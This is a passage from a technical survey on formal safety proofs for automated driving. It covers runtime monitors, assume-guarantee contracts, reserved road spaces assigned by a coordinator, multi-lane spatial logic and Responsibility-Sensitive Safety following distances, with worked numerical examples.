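The monitor tests its condition once per cycle, while the car moves continuously. One test per cycle is enough when the obstacle is a wall, because the car never reverses and the gap is therefore smallest at the end of the cycle. The monitor has already checked that the gap will be at least B(v') at that point.

The car also has room to stop at every moment in between. Let s be the distance travelled since the cycle began and a the current acceleration. The sum s + B(v) changes at the rate

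v + va/b = v(1 + a/b).

As long as the car never brakes harder than b, a is at least −b and this rate is never negative. The sum is therefore largest at the end of the cycle, so if it fits within the gap at that point, it fits throughout the cycle.

This argument holds for any cycle length Δt. Bozga and Sifakis observe that a long Δt makes a car jerky and slow to respond, but never unsafe. A longer cycle does lower the speed the car may hold. With 45 metres of road and b = 6 m/s², it may hold 22.6 m/s for one more cycle if Δt is 0.1 seconds, 20.4 m/s if Δt is 0.5 seconds, and only 14.2 m/s if Δt is 2 seconds.

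The argument depends on the obstacle standing still. Suppose a car must stay more than 10 metres behind another car travelling at a steady 14 m/s. It starts 10.2 metres behind, at 15.5 m/s, and brakes at 3 m/s² for one second. The gap shrinks to 9.8 metres after half a second and returns to 10.2 metres by the end, so a check at whole seconds would miss the violation.

Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, built a monitor for adaptive cruise control that covers the intervals between ticks. They express the safety rule as a hybrid automaton, a set of driving modes, each with its own equations of motion and its own condition for staying in the mode. At every one-second tick, the monitor calculates how distance and speed will change until the next tick. If the car is about to break its mode's condition, the monitor inserts a new command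 at that moment, without waiting for the next tick.

In their example, the car starts 95 metres behind another at 10 m/s, and a faulty controller accelerates until the distance drops below the 10-metre limit. With the monitor, the distance stayed above the limit. The monitor delayed one command to accelerate and suppressed another. It also inserted a command to hold speed at 5.22 seconds and a command to slow down at 10.67 seconds, both between ticks. Its average response time was 4.67 milliseconds per event.

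### Controlled invariant sets

The states that satisfy g ≥ B(v) form a controlled invariant set, whether or not the car has a monitor. This means that from each of these states, the car can stay in the set forever by moving in at least one way, in this case by braking fully. Sarwar and colleagues state a similar requirement for their monitors. A rule is enforceable only if, from every state that satisfies it, some action leads to another state that satisfies it.

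Every permitted action must preserve an inductive invariant, whereas a controlled invariant set requires only that each state in it have some action that keeps the system in the set. Without a monitor, the planner could accelerate out of the set. The monitor permits only the actions that stay in the set, which makes the set an inductive invariant. Designing a monitor is therefore largely a matter of finding a controlled invariant set that contains no collisions.

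The opposite of a safe state is an inevitable collision state, from which the car will hit something whatever it does. A car 40 metres from the wall at 30 m/s is in one, unless it can steer around the wall. If the car can only brake in a straight line, every state with g < B(v) is an inevitable collision state, because no action stops the car sooner than full braking. The room-to-stop condition then includes every safe state and no others, so a monitor that allowed any other state would allow a crash.

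Steering makes the safe set larger and much harder to calculate. Pek and Althoff note in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that at higher speeds a car can usually swerve into the next lane in less distance than it needs to stop. They calculate only a smaller set within the safe set, whose states they can prove safe. This makes a planner more cautious than it has to be. In one test scenario, the edge of their set was at most 3.1 metres from a limit beyond which they had ruled out any collision-free trajectory.

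They define safety recursively, calling a state safe if a collision-free trajectory leads from it to another safe state. This definition needs a base case, and they use a car standing still behind another stopped vehicle. They then work backwards in small time steps, counting a state as safe if the car can move from it without a collision to a state that is safe one step later. Induction on the number of steps shows that all these states are safe indefinitely.

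Pek and Althoff's main example shows that checking for collisions over a finite look-ahead can miss danger beyond it. A car travelling at 8.3 m/s on a two-lane urban road plans to overtake a slower vehicle and return to its lane. Pek and Althoff computed two 3.5-second trajectories for this, both free of collisions under every predicted movement of the surrounding traffic. One ends in the safe set at 10.3 m/s. The other ends 2.7 metres further on at 11.1 m/s, outside the safe set, and from there the car cannot stop without hitting the next vehicle ahead.

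A planner that checked only for collisions within 3.5 seconds would accept both trajectories. A longer horizon would detect this collision, but another trajectory could lead to a collision just after the new limit. Requiring the last state to be safe removes the problem for any horizon, and the check took less than 0.3 milliseconds. The result still depends on how other people drive. For instance, Pek and Althoff assume that a vehicle does not accelerate while another is overtaking it.

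### Promises that depend on one another

Unlike a wall, other road users make promises, and these may depend on the car's promises. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road may each promise to keep to their own side as long as the other does. One objection is that this reasoning is circular, because each promise is conditional on what the other is supposed to establish.

The objection is correct for promises in this form. If both drivers cross the middle of the road at the same moment, neither has broken their promise, because the condition on each promise is false. In symbols, "M₂ implies M₁" and "M₁ implies M₂" do not together prove M₁ or M₂. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) similarly warns that when contracts require each part of a system to stay within a given set, the conclusion for the whole system does not follow directly,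 even though it looks obvious.

In *Conjoining Specifications*, Abadi and Lamport find a related defect in the plain implication. Suppose a component breaks its guarantee after one second and its surroundings break their assumption after five. Over the whole run the assumption is false, so "A implies G" is true and the component satisfies its specification. Abadi and Lamport replace the implication with the stronger requirement that the guarantee stay true at least one step longer than the assumption.

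For the two drivers, the promise becomes: "If you have kept to your side up to and including cycle k, I will keep to mine up to and including cycle k + 1." Both must also start on their own side. If either driver ever strayed, there would be a first cycle in which it happened. Both drivers would have kept to their sides in every earlier cycle, so the promise would have required the one who strayed to stay. This is a contradiction, so neither driver ever strays. This is the same induction as for the wall.

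A control cycle tends to produce this ordering by itself, since a car commits to a motion based on what has already happened. In Bozga and Sifakis's model, the cars move assuming that the coordinating program has given them separate stretches of road. The program then assigns new stretches assuming that every car stayed within its old one. The method extends to any number of cars because each guarantee relies only on earlier ones.

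#### Promises without a delay

In continuous time there is no next cycle, and guarantees that take effect at the same instant can fail together. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud, 2024) gives an example in which a quantity x starts at zero and changes at the rate ∛w, where w is an input. The contract is that x stays at zero as long as w does. The system fulfils it because x does not change when w is zero.

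If the output is connected to the input, so that w = x, the contract's assumption and its guarantee become the same statement. One solution is x = 0 for all time. Another is x = (2t/3)^(3/2), which also starts at zero and changes at the rate ∛x, but reaches 1 after 1.5 seconds. The proof about the two drivers fails here because it needs a first moment at which somebody breaks the promise. In the second solution, the promise holds at t = 0 and is broken at every later time, and there is no earliest time after 0.

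Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud call a contract weakly satisfied if the guarantee holds for as long as the assumption does. It is strongly satisfied if the guarantee holds at the start and always outlasts the assumption by some positive time, or by one step in discrete time. They prove that strong satisfaction is enough to close a feedback loop, provided that the set of permitted outputs includes its boundary. Weak satisfaction is enough if one component feeds the next and receives nothing back.

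A margin can turn weak satisfaction into strong satisfaction. Suppose every car guarantees to stay half a metre inside the limit that its neighbours assume. A car's position changes continuously, so it needs some time to cross the half metre, and that time provides the delay that strong satisfaction requires. For quantities that can jump, the theorem requires a margin larger than the biggest possible jump.

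#### Avoiding the circle

Dardik and Kang avoid the difficulty by arranging the guarantees in a chain. One component guarantees a property R without relying on the other, and the second uses R to guarantee the system's safety property. In a car, the brakes can guarantee a deceleration of b whatever the monitor does, and the monitor can rely on that deceleration for its own guarantee. Each component needs only a local invariant that its own steps preserve, and together the local invariants form an inductive invariant for the whole system. Dardik and Kang used the method on database protocols, including one from MongoDB that existing automatic techniques could not verify, though they had to guide part of that proof by hand.

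Whether a proof is circular may matter less than it appears. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that, for the circular rules it defines, a program can efficiently convert a circular proof into a non-circular one, or the reverse. Properly ordered circular proofs are therefore no less reliable than non-circular ones.

#### Promises to move

Ordering the guarantees in time is not enough to prove progress. If two cars are waiting at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge, and each is guaranteed to cross eventually if the other does, both could wait forever. Neither guarantee is broken in any particular cycle, so there is no first failure for the induction to rule out. Delaying each guarantee by a cycle does not help, but giving one car priority would.

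In *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, McMillan notes that earlier methods for resolving circular arguments applied only to safety, and presents a rule that also covers progress. He tested it on a processor that executes instructions out of order. Rushby (2001) proved the rule sound with the PVS theorem prover in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*. A proof that traffic keeps moving must therefore use a rule of this kind or avoid circular reasoning.

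### Contracts computed for emergency braking

When several components have contracts, their combination can require something that none of them mentions. Narter and colleagues extended Pacti, an open-source program for working with contracts, so that it can calculate such requirements for systems that run in steps. Their example is an emergency-braking system with two main components:

- The supervisor receives the distance d to an obstacle and sends the vehicle a mode and a speed command u. It orders a stop when d is 10 metres or less, slows the car between 10 and 15 metres, and otherwise treats the road as clear and tells the car to move, with u between d/10 and d/5.
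- The vehicle assumes that a command to move is at least 2 m/s. It guarantees that one second later its speed will be within 0.5 m/s of the command.

Pacti combined the two contracts and produced a new assumption that the obstacle is at least 20 metres away whenever the road counts as clear. Neither contract states this requirement, and the supervisor's contract assumes a distance of at least 20 metres only at the start. The requirement is needed because, with an obstacle at 18 metres, the supervisor could command 1.8 m/s, which the vehicle does not accept as a command to move. Narter and colleagues show that this is the weakest condition that removes the conflict.

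The calculation turns the conflict into an assumption about the environment. Any distance above 15 metres counts as clear, so the combined contract assumes that the obstacle is never between 15 and 20 metres away. A car approaching a parked lorry cannot satisfy this assumption. In the model, a car that is 20 to 30 metres away is still at least 15.5 metres away one second later, so it cannot skip the band between 15 and 20 metres. The designer would have to change one of the components, for example by making the car start to slow at 20 metres.

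Pacti can also derive the contract that a supervisor must meet from a contract for the whole system and a contract for the vehicle. In the example, the speed one second later, in metres per second, must be at most d − 1, which leaves a metre to spare. The vehicle may exceed its command by 0.5 m/s, so Pacti derived the requirement u ≤ d − 1.5. Both calculations together took a median of 0.93 seconds.

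The target contract looks one second ahead, as Narter and colleagues acknowledge, and at motorway speed it would fail just as the similar check did at the wall. In the example, commands never exceed 6 m/s, and the modelled vehicle can almost stop within a second. The guarantee is still not inductive, because the contract assumes that the obstacle is at least 1.5 metres away but guarantees only that 1 metre will remain. A vehicle ordered to stop may still creep forward at 0.5 m/s, so in one second it can move from 1.5 metres away to 1 metre, where the contract no longer applies. Apart from the thresholds of 10 and 15 metres, the numbers are illustrative, and the example shows how to calculate contracts rather than proving that the car never crashes.

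Such a proof would need little more, at least for a fixed obstacle. If the designer has resolved the conflict between 15 and 20 metres, and the vehicle's speed is exactly zero after an order to stop, then d ≥ 7.5 is an inductive invariant. It rules out a collision, and it holds initially because the car starts at least 20 metres away. If d is 10 metres or less, the car stands still and d does not change. If d is more than 10 metres, the car covers at most a fifth of the distance plus half a metre in the next second, which leaves more than 7.5 metres.

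## Non-overlapping reserved spaces

The clear road in front of a car usually ends at another moving car, which can brake and turn, rather than at a fixed wall. Bozga and Sifakis handle this by temporarily reserving a stretch of road for each car that no other car may enter. They call this reserved space the car's free space. Each car then faces the wall problem again, with the end of its own space as the wall. The spaces must still be assigned so that they never overlap.

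### The map and the coordinator

The map is a graph whose edges are one-way pieces of road. A position is an edge and a distance along it. Every car has an itinerary, its route through the graph from its current position. Edges that cross or come close to each other away from their endpoints form a junction. Where edges merge outside a junction, the map records which one has priority. Each edge has a speed limit.

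A central program, the Runtime, coordinates the cars. For each car it keeps a length f, and the car's reserved space is the next f metres of its itinerary. During each cycle the car covers δ metres and then reports its new position, speed and remaining itinerary. The Runtime updates the map, calculates a new length f' for each car and sends it out before the next cycle begins.

Two reserved spaces are non-crossing if they share no position and do not enter the same junction. They may touch at an endpoint, so one car's space can end exactly where the next car's begins.

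### Two contracts

A car's contract is the one from the wall example, with f in place of the gap. The car may assume B(v) ≤ f and must guarantee δ + B(v') ≤ f. It must also follow its itinerary and leave the remaining part unchanged.

The contract for the Runtime covers all the cars together:

- Assume that every car has moved between 0 and f metres, and that the unused remainders of their spaces, each f − δ metres long, are non-crossing.
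- Guarantee that every new space is at least as long as the remainder (f' ≥ f − δ), and that the new spaces are non-crossing.

Under its first guarantee, the Runtime may extend a car's reserved space but may never take back road that the car has not yet used. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs 58.8 metres to stop, and its reserved space might be only that long. If the Runtime gave the last ten metres to another car, the first car could not stop before entering them.

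### The invariant and its proof

The main theorem of Bozga and Sifakis is that if every car and the Runtime fulfil their contracts, two conditions survive every cycle:

- Every car has v ≥ 0 and B(v) ≤ f.
- No two reserved spaces cross.

Together they form an inductive invariant. They hold initially if, for instance, all the cars are parked in separate places. The proof that a cycle preserves them has two steps, one for the cars and one for the Runtime.

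**The cars move.** At the start of the cycle B(v) ≤ f, as each car's contract assumes. As with the wall, each car therefore stays inside its reserved space and could still stop within the remainder, so B(v') ≤ f − δ. Each remainder is part of the old space, and the old spaces did not overlap, so the remainders cannot overlap either.

**The Runtime assigns new spaces.** The first step established everything the Runtime's contract assumes, so the Runtime assigns new spaces that do not cross, each with f' ≥ f − δ. Every car therefore has B(v') ≤ f − δ ≤ f', and both conditions hold again.

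The cars cannot collide during a cycle, because each car stays within its own reserved space and the spaces change only between cycles. The proof works for any number of cars and does not require comparing their speeds.

The Runtime needs an option that always fulfils its contract, just as the car always has full braking. It can leave each car the unused remainder of its reserved space, f' = f − δ. The lengths then satisfy the first guarantee exactly, and the remainders do not cross, by assumption. If the Runtime did this forever, all the cars would come to a halt.

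The same option lets the scheme tolerate lost messages. A car that receives no message from the Runtime can subtract δ from its old f and continue, because the Runtime cannot have given the remainder to another car. If a car's report is lost, the Runtime can keep all of that car's old space reserved until the next report arrives.

### Choosing a speed

Bozga and Sifakis describe a simple controller that fulfils the car's contract. In each cycle, the controller accelerates the car at a fixed rate a if the car could still stop within f afterwards. If not, it holds the car's speed if that passes the same test, and otherwise brakes at b.

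The paper's example values are Δt = 1 s, a = 2.5 m/s² and b = 3.4 m/s². With these values, suppose a car travels at 10 m/s with 30 metres reserved, and the Runtime grants it no more space, perhaps because a queue has formed ahead. In each cycle, the car compares its remaining space with the distance each action would require.

| Cycle | Speed (m/s) | Space left (m) | Needed to accelerate (m) | Needed to hold (m) | Action | Distance covered (m) |
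|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 34.2 | 24.7 | Hold | 10.0 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 34.2 | 24.7 | Brake | 8.3 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 11.7 | 20.0 | 13.0 | Brake | 4.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 9.2 | 4.7 | Hold | 3.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 4.7 | Brake to a stop | 1.5 |

The car stops with about 2.1 metres of its space unused.

In the fifth cycle, the car stops before the full second has passed. The table uses the true stopping distance, v²/2b = 1.5 metres, which fulfils the contract, instead of the 3.6 metres the published rule would give.

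The car now cannot move until the Runtime grants it more road. To set off, it would have to accelerate for a whole cycle and still be able to stop, which takes aΔt²/2 + B(aΔt) = 2.17 metres, but it has only 2.09 metres. A controller with more than three rates to choose from would leave less of its space unused, and Bozga and Sifakis report that the policy approaches the shortest possible travel time as the choice of rates becomes finer. A controller that leaves more space unused is just as safe.

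### Traffic rules as limits on space

A car with f metres of reserved space must drive slowly enough to stop within f metres. The Runtime can therefore enforce a traffic rule by setting where a space ends, without any information about the car's controller.

Bozga and Sifakis write each rule in temporal logic, in the form "always, if a certain situation holds now, then the ego vehicle's speed must satisfy a certain condition in the next cycle". The condition is of one of two types, and each has a direct translation:

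- "The car must be able to stop before point x" becomes "the reserved space must not extend beyond x".
- "The car must not exceed speed u" becomes "the reserved space must not extend more than B(u) ahead of the car".

The main rules then translate as follows.

| Traffic rule | Furthest point at which the reserved space may end |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | That car's position |
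| Approach a stop sign | The sign |
| Wait at the sign while another car crosses, or has waited longer, or has priority after an equal wait | The waiting car's own position |
| Give way at a merge | The merge point |
| Obey the speed limit u | B(u) ahead of the car |
| Slow down for a lower limit u on the next edge | B(u) beyond the start of that edge |

In each cycle, the Runtime finds every rule that applies to a car and ends the car's reserved space at the nearest of the points those rules give. It also never extends a space past the end of the edge on which the space currently ends. Otherwise, a space could extend past a merge point before the Runtime had determined which car goes first.

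The translation can be stricter than the rule. In a 50 km/h zone, with b = 3.4 m/s², a car never receives more than 28.4 metres, even on an empty road. To hold speed v for another cycle of length Δt, it needs vΔt + B(v) metres, so with a one-second cycle it can hold only about 39 km/h. With a 0.1-second cycle, it could hold 49 km/h. A Runtime for real traffic would therefore need short cycles.

The rule for following also requires a long gap. It ends the follower's reserved space at the position of the car ahead, as if that car could stop instantly, and ignores the distance the leader would need to brake. At 30 m/s the follower has to stay at least 132 metres behind, a gap of 4.4 seconds, more than double the two seconds that driving instructors commonly recommend.

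Limits on space could conflict with the guarantee that the Runtime never takes back road it has given to a car. Bozga and Sifakis prove that their rules never require it to do so, provided that the speed limits on the map are compatible with the cars' brakes. An edge that leads to a stop sign or a merge must be at least as long as the braking distance from its own speed limit. Where the limit drops from one edge to the next, the first edge must be long enough for a car to slow to the new limit. For example, an edge with a limit of 90 km/h that leads to one with a limit of 50 km/h must be at least 63.5 metres long if the brakes deliver 3.4 m/s².

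The proof leaves out traffic lights, which would need further assumptions about how the lights work and how crossing cars behave. One likely difficulty is a car that enters on green and is still in the junction when the other road's light changes. The method also works only for rules that cap a car's speed. The Runtime can let a car go faster by granting it more road, but it cannot make the car use that road, so it cannot enforce a minimum speed.

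As of 2022, the implementation was a prototype simulator, shown with 5 and 18 vehicles. Bozga and Sifakis give no measurements of traffic flow.

### Junctions, car length and changes of route

Non-crossing spaces may not enter the same junction, so one reservation there excludes all others. The map groups edges so that if path A crosses path B, and B crosses path C, all three belong to one junction, even if A and C never meet. At an ordinary crossroads, an eastbound and a westbound car going straight on would pass each other safely, but both paths cross the northbound one, so the Runtime may admit only one of the two cars at a time. A car that accelerates from rest at 2.5 m/s² takes four seconds to clear 20 metres, so a junction of that length could pass at most about 15 cars a minute from all directions together.

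Bozga and Sifakis note that the method extends to reserved spaces defined as areas of road, in which case a car's braking area must lie inside its reserved area. The Runtime could then admit both cars as long as their reserved areas don't overlap, but checking for overlaps would take more computation.

**Car length.** The model treats each car as a point, and the car's reserved space runs forward from that point. If the point is the front bumper, the body of the car lies outside its own space. The car behind could then reserve the road under it, up to the front bumper, and a junction would count as empty while the back of a car was still in it.

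The remedy is to measure position at the rear bumper and replace B(v) with L + B(v), where L is the car's length. At 10 m/s, a 4.5-metre car then needs 19.2 metres instead of 14.7. The induction still holds because, while the car brakes, the distance it has covered plus the distance it still needs stays equal to B(v), and adding L to both sides preserves the equality. A parked car now correctly needs a space of length L.

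A reserved space belongs to a particular itinerary. Suppose a car has reserved 30 metres straight ahead, and its planner then changes the route to turn off at a fork after 20 metres. The last 10 metres of its space are now on the wrong road, and another car may have reserved space on the new one. The contract rules this out by requiring the car to keep the rest of its itinerary.

Real cars sometimes change routes, and the invariant determines when they can do so safely. On the new route, the car has reserved only the 20 metres up to the fork, so it may switch if B(v) ≤ 20. At 10 m/s it needs 14.7 metres and may switch at once. At 13 m/s it needs 24.9 metres, so it must first slow down, reserve space on the other branch, or stay on its old route. For the same reason, a car may swerve into the next lane to avoid an obstacle only if it has already reserved space there.

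### Claiming a lane before reserving it

*An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres* (Hilscher, Linker and colleagues, 2011) had used reserved spaces a decade earlier to prove that lane changes on a motorway are safe. In its model, each car announces the space it wants and checks for conflicts with other cars, without a coordinator.

A car's space is its safety envelope, which consists of its physical length plus its braking distance. The envelope starts at the car's position and runs forward, so the car's length is included from the outset. Each car holds a reservation for its envelope on the lane it is using, or on two neighbouring lanes while it moves between them. Before it changes lanes it makes a claim, the equivalent of switching on the indicator. A claim covers the same stretch of road on the neighbouring lane, but does not yet entitle the car to drive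 there. The procedure is:

1. The car claims its envelope on the neighbouring lane.
2. It checks whether the claim overlaps any other car's reservation or claim. If it does, the car withdraws the claim and stays in its lane.
3. If there is no overlap, it turns the claim into a reservation, within a fixed time limit.
4. It moves across while holding both lanes, and then gives up the old one.

The claim matters when two cars try to enter the same gap. If cars reserved road directly, one in the left lane and one in the right could both detect an empty middle lane and move into it. With claims, each car detects the other's claim before either has the right to move. Hilscher and colleagues remark that an earlier safety analysis from a Californian research project on automated highways did not cover this case.

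#### The disjointness property

To state such conditions precisely, Hilscher and colleagues invented multi-lane spatial logic. In this logic, re(c) describes a stretch of one lane that car c has reserved, cl(c) a stretch that it has claimed, and ⟨φ⟩ means that φ is true somewhere in view. The safety property is

for all cars c and d, if c ≠ d, then ¬⟨re(c) ∧ re(d)⟩.

In words, no piece of road is reserved for two different cars. The second step of the procedure similarly checks whether the car's own claim overlaps another car's claim or reservation.

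Linker and Hilscher (2015) illustrate the check with a snapshot of traffic in *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic*. Reading their numbers as metres, car E is at position 14 in lane 2 and has reserved its 13-metre envelope, from 14 to 27. Car A is changing lanes and has reserved both lanes from 28 to 38. Car B is behind E in lane 1, at position 3.5, and has reserved 11.5 metres, up to 15. None of these reservations overlap. E now claims lane 1 from 14 to 27. The claim overlaps B's reservation between 14 and 15, so E has to withdraw it, even though B itself may be several metres back.

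#### The induction

The proof of Hilscher and colleagues is an induction over transitions. A transition is any single change to the traffic: time passes, a car changes its acceleration, or a car makes or withdraws a claim or a reservation. The first three assumptions are:

- **A1:** The traffic is safe at the start.
- **A2:** Every car has a distance controller that keeps reservations disjoint while time passes and accelerations change.
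- **A3:** Every car follows the lane-change procedure.

Suppose the traffic is safe after k transitions. If the next transition is time passing or a car changing its acceleration, the traffic stays safe by A2. Making or withdrawing a claim doesn't change any reservation, and giving up a reservation only shrinks the reserved space. Only a transition that turns a claim into a reservation could make the traffic unsafe.

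A3 allows that transition only when the claim overlaps no other car's reservation. The car's existing reservation doesn't overlap another car's either, because the traffic was safe before the transition. By the *Reservation Lemma*, the new reservation covers exactly the old reservation and the old claim together. It therefore overlaps no other car's reservation, and the traffic is safe after k + 1 transitions. The argument involves only two cars at a time but holds for any number on the motorway.

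Linker and Hilscher later derived the Reservation Lemma formally in an extended version of the logic. They also showed that each transition preserves a set of sanity conditions. For example, a car never reserves more than two lanes and never makes a claim while it has two reserved. The extended logic is undecidable, meaning no program can determine for every formula whether it is true, so proofs of this kind may need human guidance.

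A2 is a large assumption, because it contains the whole problem of following another car safely. The 2011 proof leaves out speeds and brakes by design. Olderog, Ravn and Wisniewski, in *Linking Discrete and Continuous Models, Applied to Traffic Manoeuvrers*, connect the spatial model to a continuous model of how cars move. The car contract of Bozga and Sifakis could also fill this gap, because a car that always keeps its braking distance within a space no other car can enter also keeps its envelope clear of the others. Their later proof handles braking, so it complements the 2011 proof, which handles lanes.

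#### What each car can see

The procedure requires each car to have the full envelope of its neighbours, including their braking distances, but no camera can measure how hard another car can brake. In the snapshot, if B is 4.5 metres long, its body ends at position 8. A car that detected only bodies would measure six metres between B's body and E's claim and would treat the lane as free.

Hilscher and colleagues offer a second procedure for cars that know only their own braking distance. The car that wants to change lanes broadcasts a request. A car behind it on the target lane answers yes if the claim does not overlap its own envelope. It then refuses any other car's request to enter the space between them. If no car answers within the time limit, the first car may change lanes only if it sees no car behind it on the target lane.

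This last case needs a fourth assumption, A4, that a car can see at least as far as the longest possible envelope. A car that approaches at 36 m/s (130 km/h) and brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs about 190 metres to stop, so the car in front would have to see at least that far back.

Linker (2017), in *Hybrid Multi-Lane Spatial Logic*, checked the argument with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a proof. The safety theorem holds when cars have perfect sensors. The same theorem and proof also pass the check when cars can see only the bodies of other cars, but Linker calls this theorem flawed because it describes reservations only as one particular car perceives them. Linker constructed a situation that looks safe to one car while another perceives two overlapping reservations. The repaired version forbids a reservation if either of the two cars involved perceives a conflict, so the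 cars have to communicate. Isabelle verified the flawed theorem's proof, but this check did not establish that the theorem still meant what readers would take it to mean.

In *Proving Safety of Traffic Manoeuvres on Country Roads*, Hilscher, Linker and Olderog (2013) adapted the method to roads with oncoming traffic. They needed more detailed sensor models and a way to measure lengths, but could still keep the argument about space separate from the cars' motion.

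### What a coordinator needs from real roads

Both proofs assume that every vehicle takes part. The Runtime also requires each car's position and intended route, and a map of every place where two paths cross. Cars must stay within the space it grants them. Bozga and Sifakis suggest that separate Runtimes could control access to individual junctions, instead of one central computer. An operator might meet these conditions in a port or a mine where it controls all the vehicles. On a public road, cyclists and human drivers don't report their routes or agree to stay within a granted space. The Runtime could reserve space for them, but it would have to estimate how far they might go and in which direction.

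Radio standards exist for part of the task. SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) defines messages that vehicles can use to share and coordinate manoeuvres. A technical report by ETSI (2024), the European telecommunications standards body, includes a "prescriptive" class of cooperation and gives central supervision of fully automated vehicles as its example. A message format lets a coordinator send instructions, but does not require anyone to install the equipment or obey the instructions.

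*CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a coordinator for mixed traffic in the CARLA simulator. A roadside unit combines its own sensor data with data from nearby automated cars and predicts where all road users will be over the next three seconds. When it finds that some of the automated cars' plans are dangerous, it overrides those cars' planners with a compatible set of trajectories. It cannot control human drivers or pedestrians. On 46 routes with two to eight automated cars each, total collisions across seven driving systems fell from 371 to 30, and deadlocks fell from 56 to 18.

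A comparison by Wang and colleagues supports the central idea of reserved spaces. They kept the same perception and hazard detection but gave each endangered car the trajectory that was best for it alone. With the one driving system they tried this on, collisions rose to nearly four times the number without any intervention. Trajectories that are sensible individually can still lead two cars to the same piece of road.

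Wang and colleagues say that the roadside unit aims to keep the scene safe from one step to the next, given accurate perception and prediction and cars that follow their assigned trajectories closely. It does not guarantee safety. Most of the remaining failures came from imperfect perception. In others, the cars were already too close together when the unit intervened, and it could only order them all to stop. Braking is the fallback here too, but the cars have not reserved the road they need for braking, so they may not have enough room to stop.

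The two designs also respond differently when the radio fails. In the *CoSafe* tests, a car that received no instruction followed its own planner, so a lost message could leave it following a dangerous plan. With reserved spaces, a car that receives no message gets no new road and has to stop within the space it already holds. This is safer, but the car cannot drive where there is no coordinator. *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* therefore removes the coordinator and uses right-of-way rules to determine which part of the road each car may use.

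## Safe distances between independent drivers

Without a coordinator, a car has to work out how much road it can use, based on what its sensors detect and what it may assume about other drivers. These assumptions can replace the coordinator only if everyone shares them. For example, if a car sets its following distance on the assumption that the car ahead will never brake harder than 8 m/s², the car ahead has to respect that limit.

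Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is Mobileye's set of such assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based it on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. They turned five informal rules into formulas: don't hit the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

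In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) describes each of the resulting safety rules as a condition paired with a response, written for one kind of traffic situation. The car can check the condition immediately from current positions and speeds. The response, such as braking, avoids a collision if the car starts it while the condition holds. In the wall example, the condition was having room to stop, and the response was full braking.

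### The distance to the car ahead

Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car in a single lane. The follower's speed is v and the leader's is u. The safe distance also depends on four agreed numbers:

- ρ, the follower's response time;
- a, the most the follower may accelerate during that time;
- b, the braking the follower guarantees afterwards;
- c, the hardest braking it has to expect from the leader.

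In the worst case, the leader starts to brake at c just as the follower starts to accelerate at a. Before it responds, the follower covers vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aρ. It then needs another (v + aρ)²/2b to stop. The leader meanwhile moves u²/2c further down the road before it stops, and the follower can use that distance too. The safe gap between the two bumpers is therefore

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c,

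or zero if this comes out negative.

If both cars travel at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s², the follower covers 15.4 metres before it starts braking. By then it has reached 31.5 m/s, and it needs another 124 metres to stop. The leader stops in 56.25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 83.2 metres, and the table shows how it changes with the assumptions about braking.

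| Follower's braking b | Leader's hardest braking c | Safe distance | Time gap at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83.2 m | 2.8 s |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 41.8 m | 1.4 s |
| 4 m/s² | stops instantly | 139.4 m | 4.6 s |

The last row gives the gap needed if the leader could stop instantly, which is also the assumption behind reserved spaces. The RSS gap is 56 metres shorter because RSS assumes the leader needs some distance to stop.

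### The required response and the proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the gap is shorter than d. The follower must then respond as follows:

1. For the first ρ seconds, it may do anything except accelerate faster than a.
2. After that, it brakes at b or harder until the gap is safe again.
3. If it has stopped and the gap is still unsafe, it does not set off.

The leader's only duty is never to brake harder than c.

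The proof divides the drive into stretches that each begin with a safe gap. The first begins when the follower sets off, which it may do only if the gap is safe. If the gap stays safe, there is no collision, since the gap would have to become unsafe before it could reach zero. Otherwise, the follower responds when the gap first falls below the safe distance d, and this response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. A new stretch begins as soon as the gap is safe again or, if the follower has stopped, when it is next allowed to move. By induction over the stretches, the follower never hits the leader.

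To show that the response prevents a collision, the proof compares the cars' stopping points, the places where they would come to rest if they began braking now, with the follower decelerating at b and the leader at c. The follower's stopping point never moves forward while it brakes at b or harder, and the leader's never moves back as long as it brakes no harder than c. The safe distance guarantees that the follower's stopping point is behind the leader's even after the worst possible response time, so it stays behind while the follower brakes.

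#### Why the leader must be able to brake as hard

Two vehicles can collide while braking even if the follower's stopping point is behind the leader's. For example, a follower at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² and a leader at 10 m/s that brakes at 2 m/s², perhaps an overloaded lorry, both need 25 metres to stop. If they start five metres apart and brake at the same moment, their stopping points are also five metres apart. But the gap after t seconds is 5 − 10t + 3t² metres, which reaches zero after about 0.6 seconds. The follower hits the lorry while travelling about 6 m/s faster.

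A crash like this is impossible if c is at least b. Suppose the bumpers touched while the stopping points were still in the right order. The follower's braking distance would then be shorter than the leader's, so v²/2b < u²/2c. Since b is no larger than c, v < u. A slower follower is falling back, so it cannot have just caught up. Hasuo reaches the same conclusion by comparing the two cars' speeds over time in four cases, and notes that the assumption about braking is crucial.

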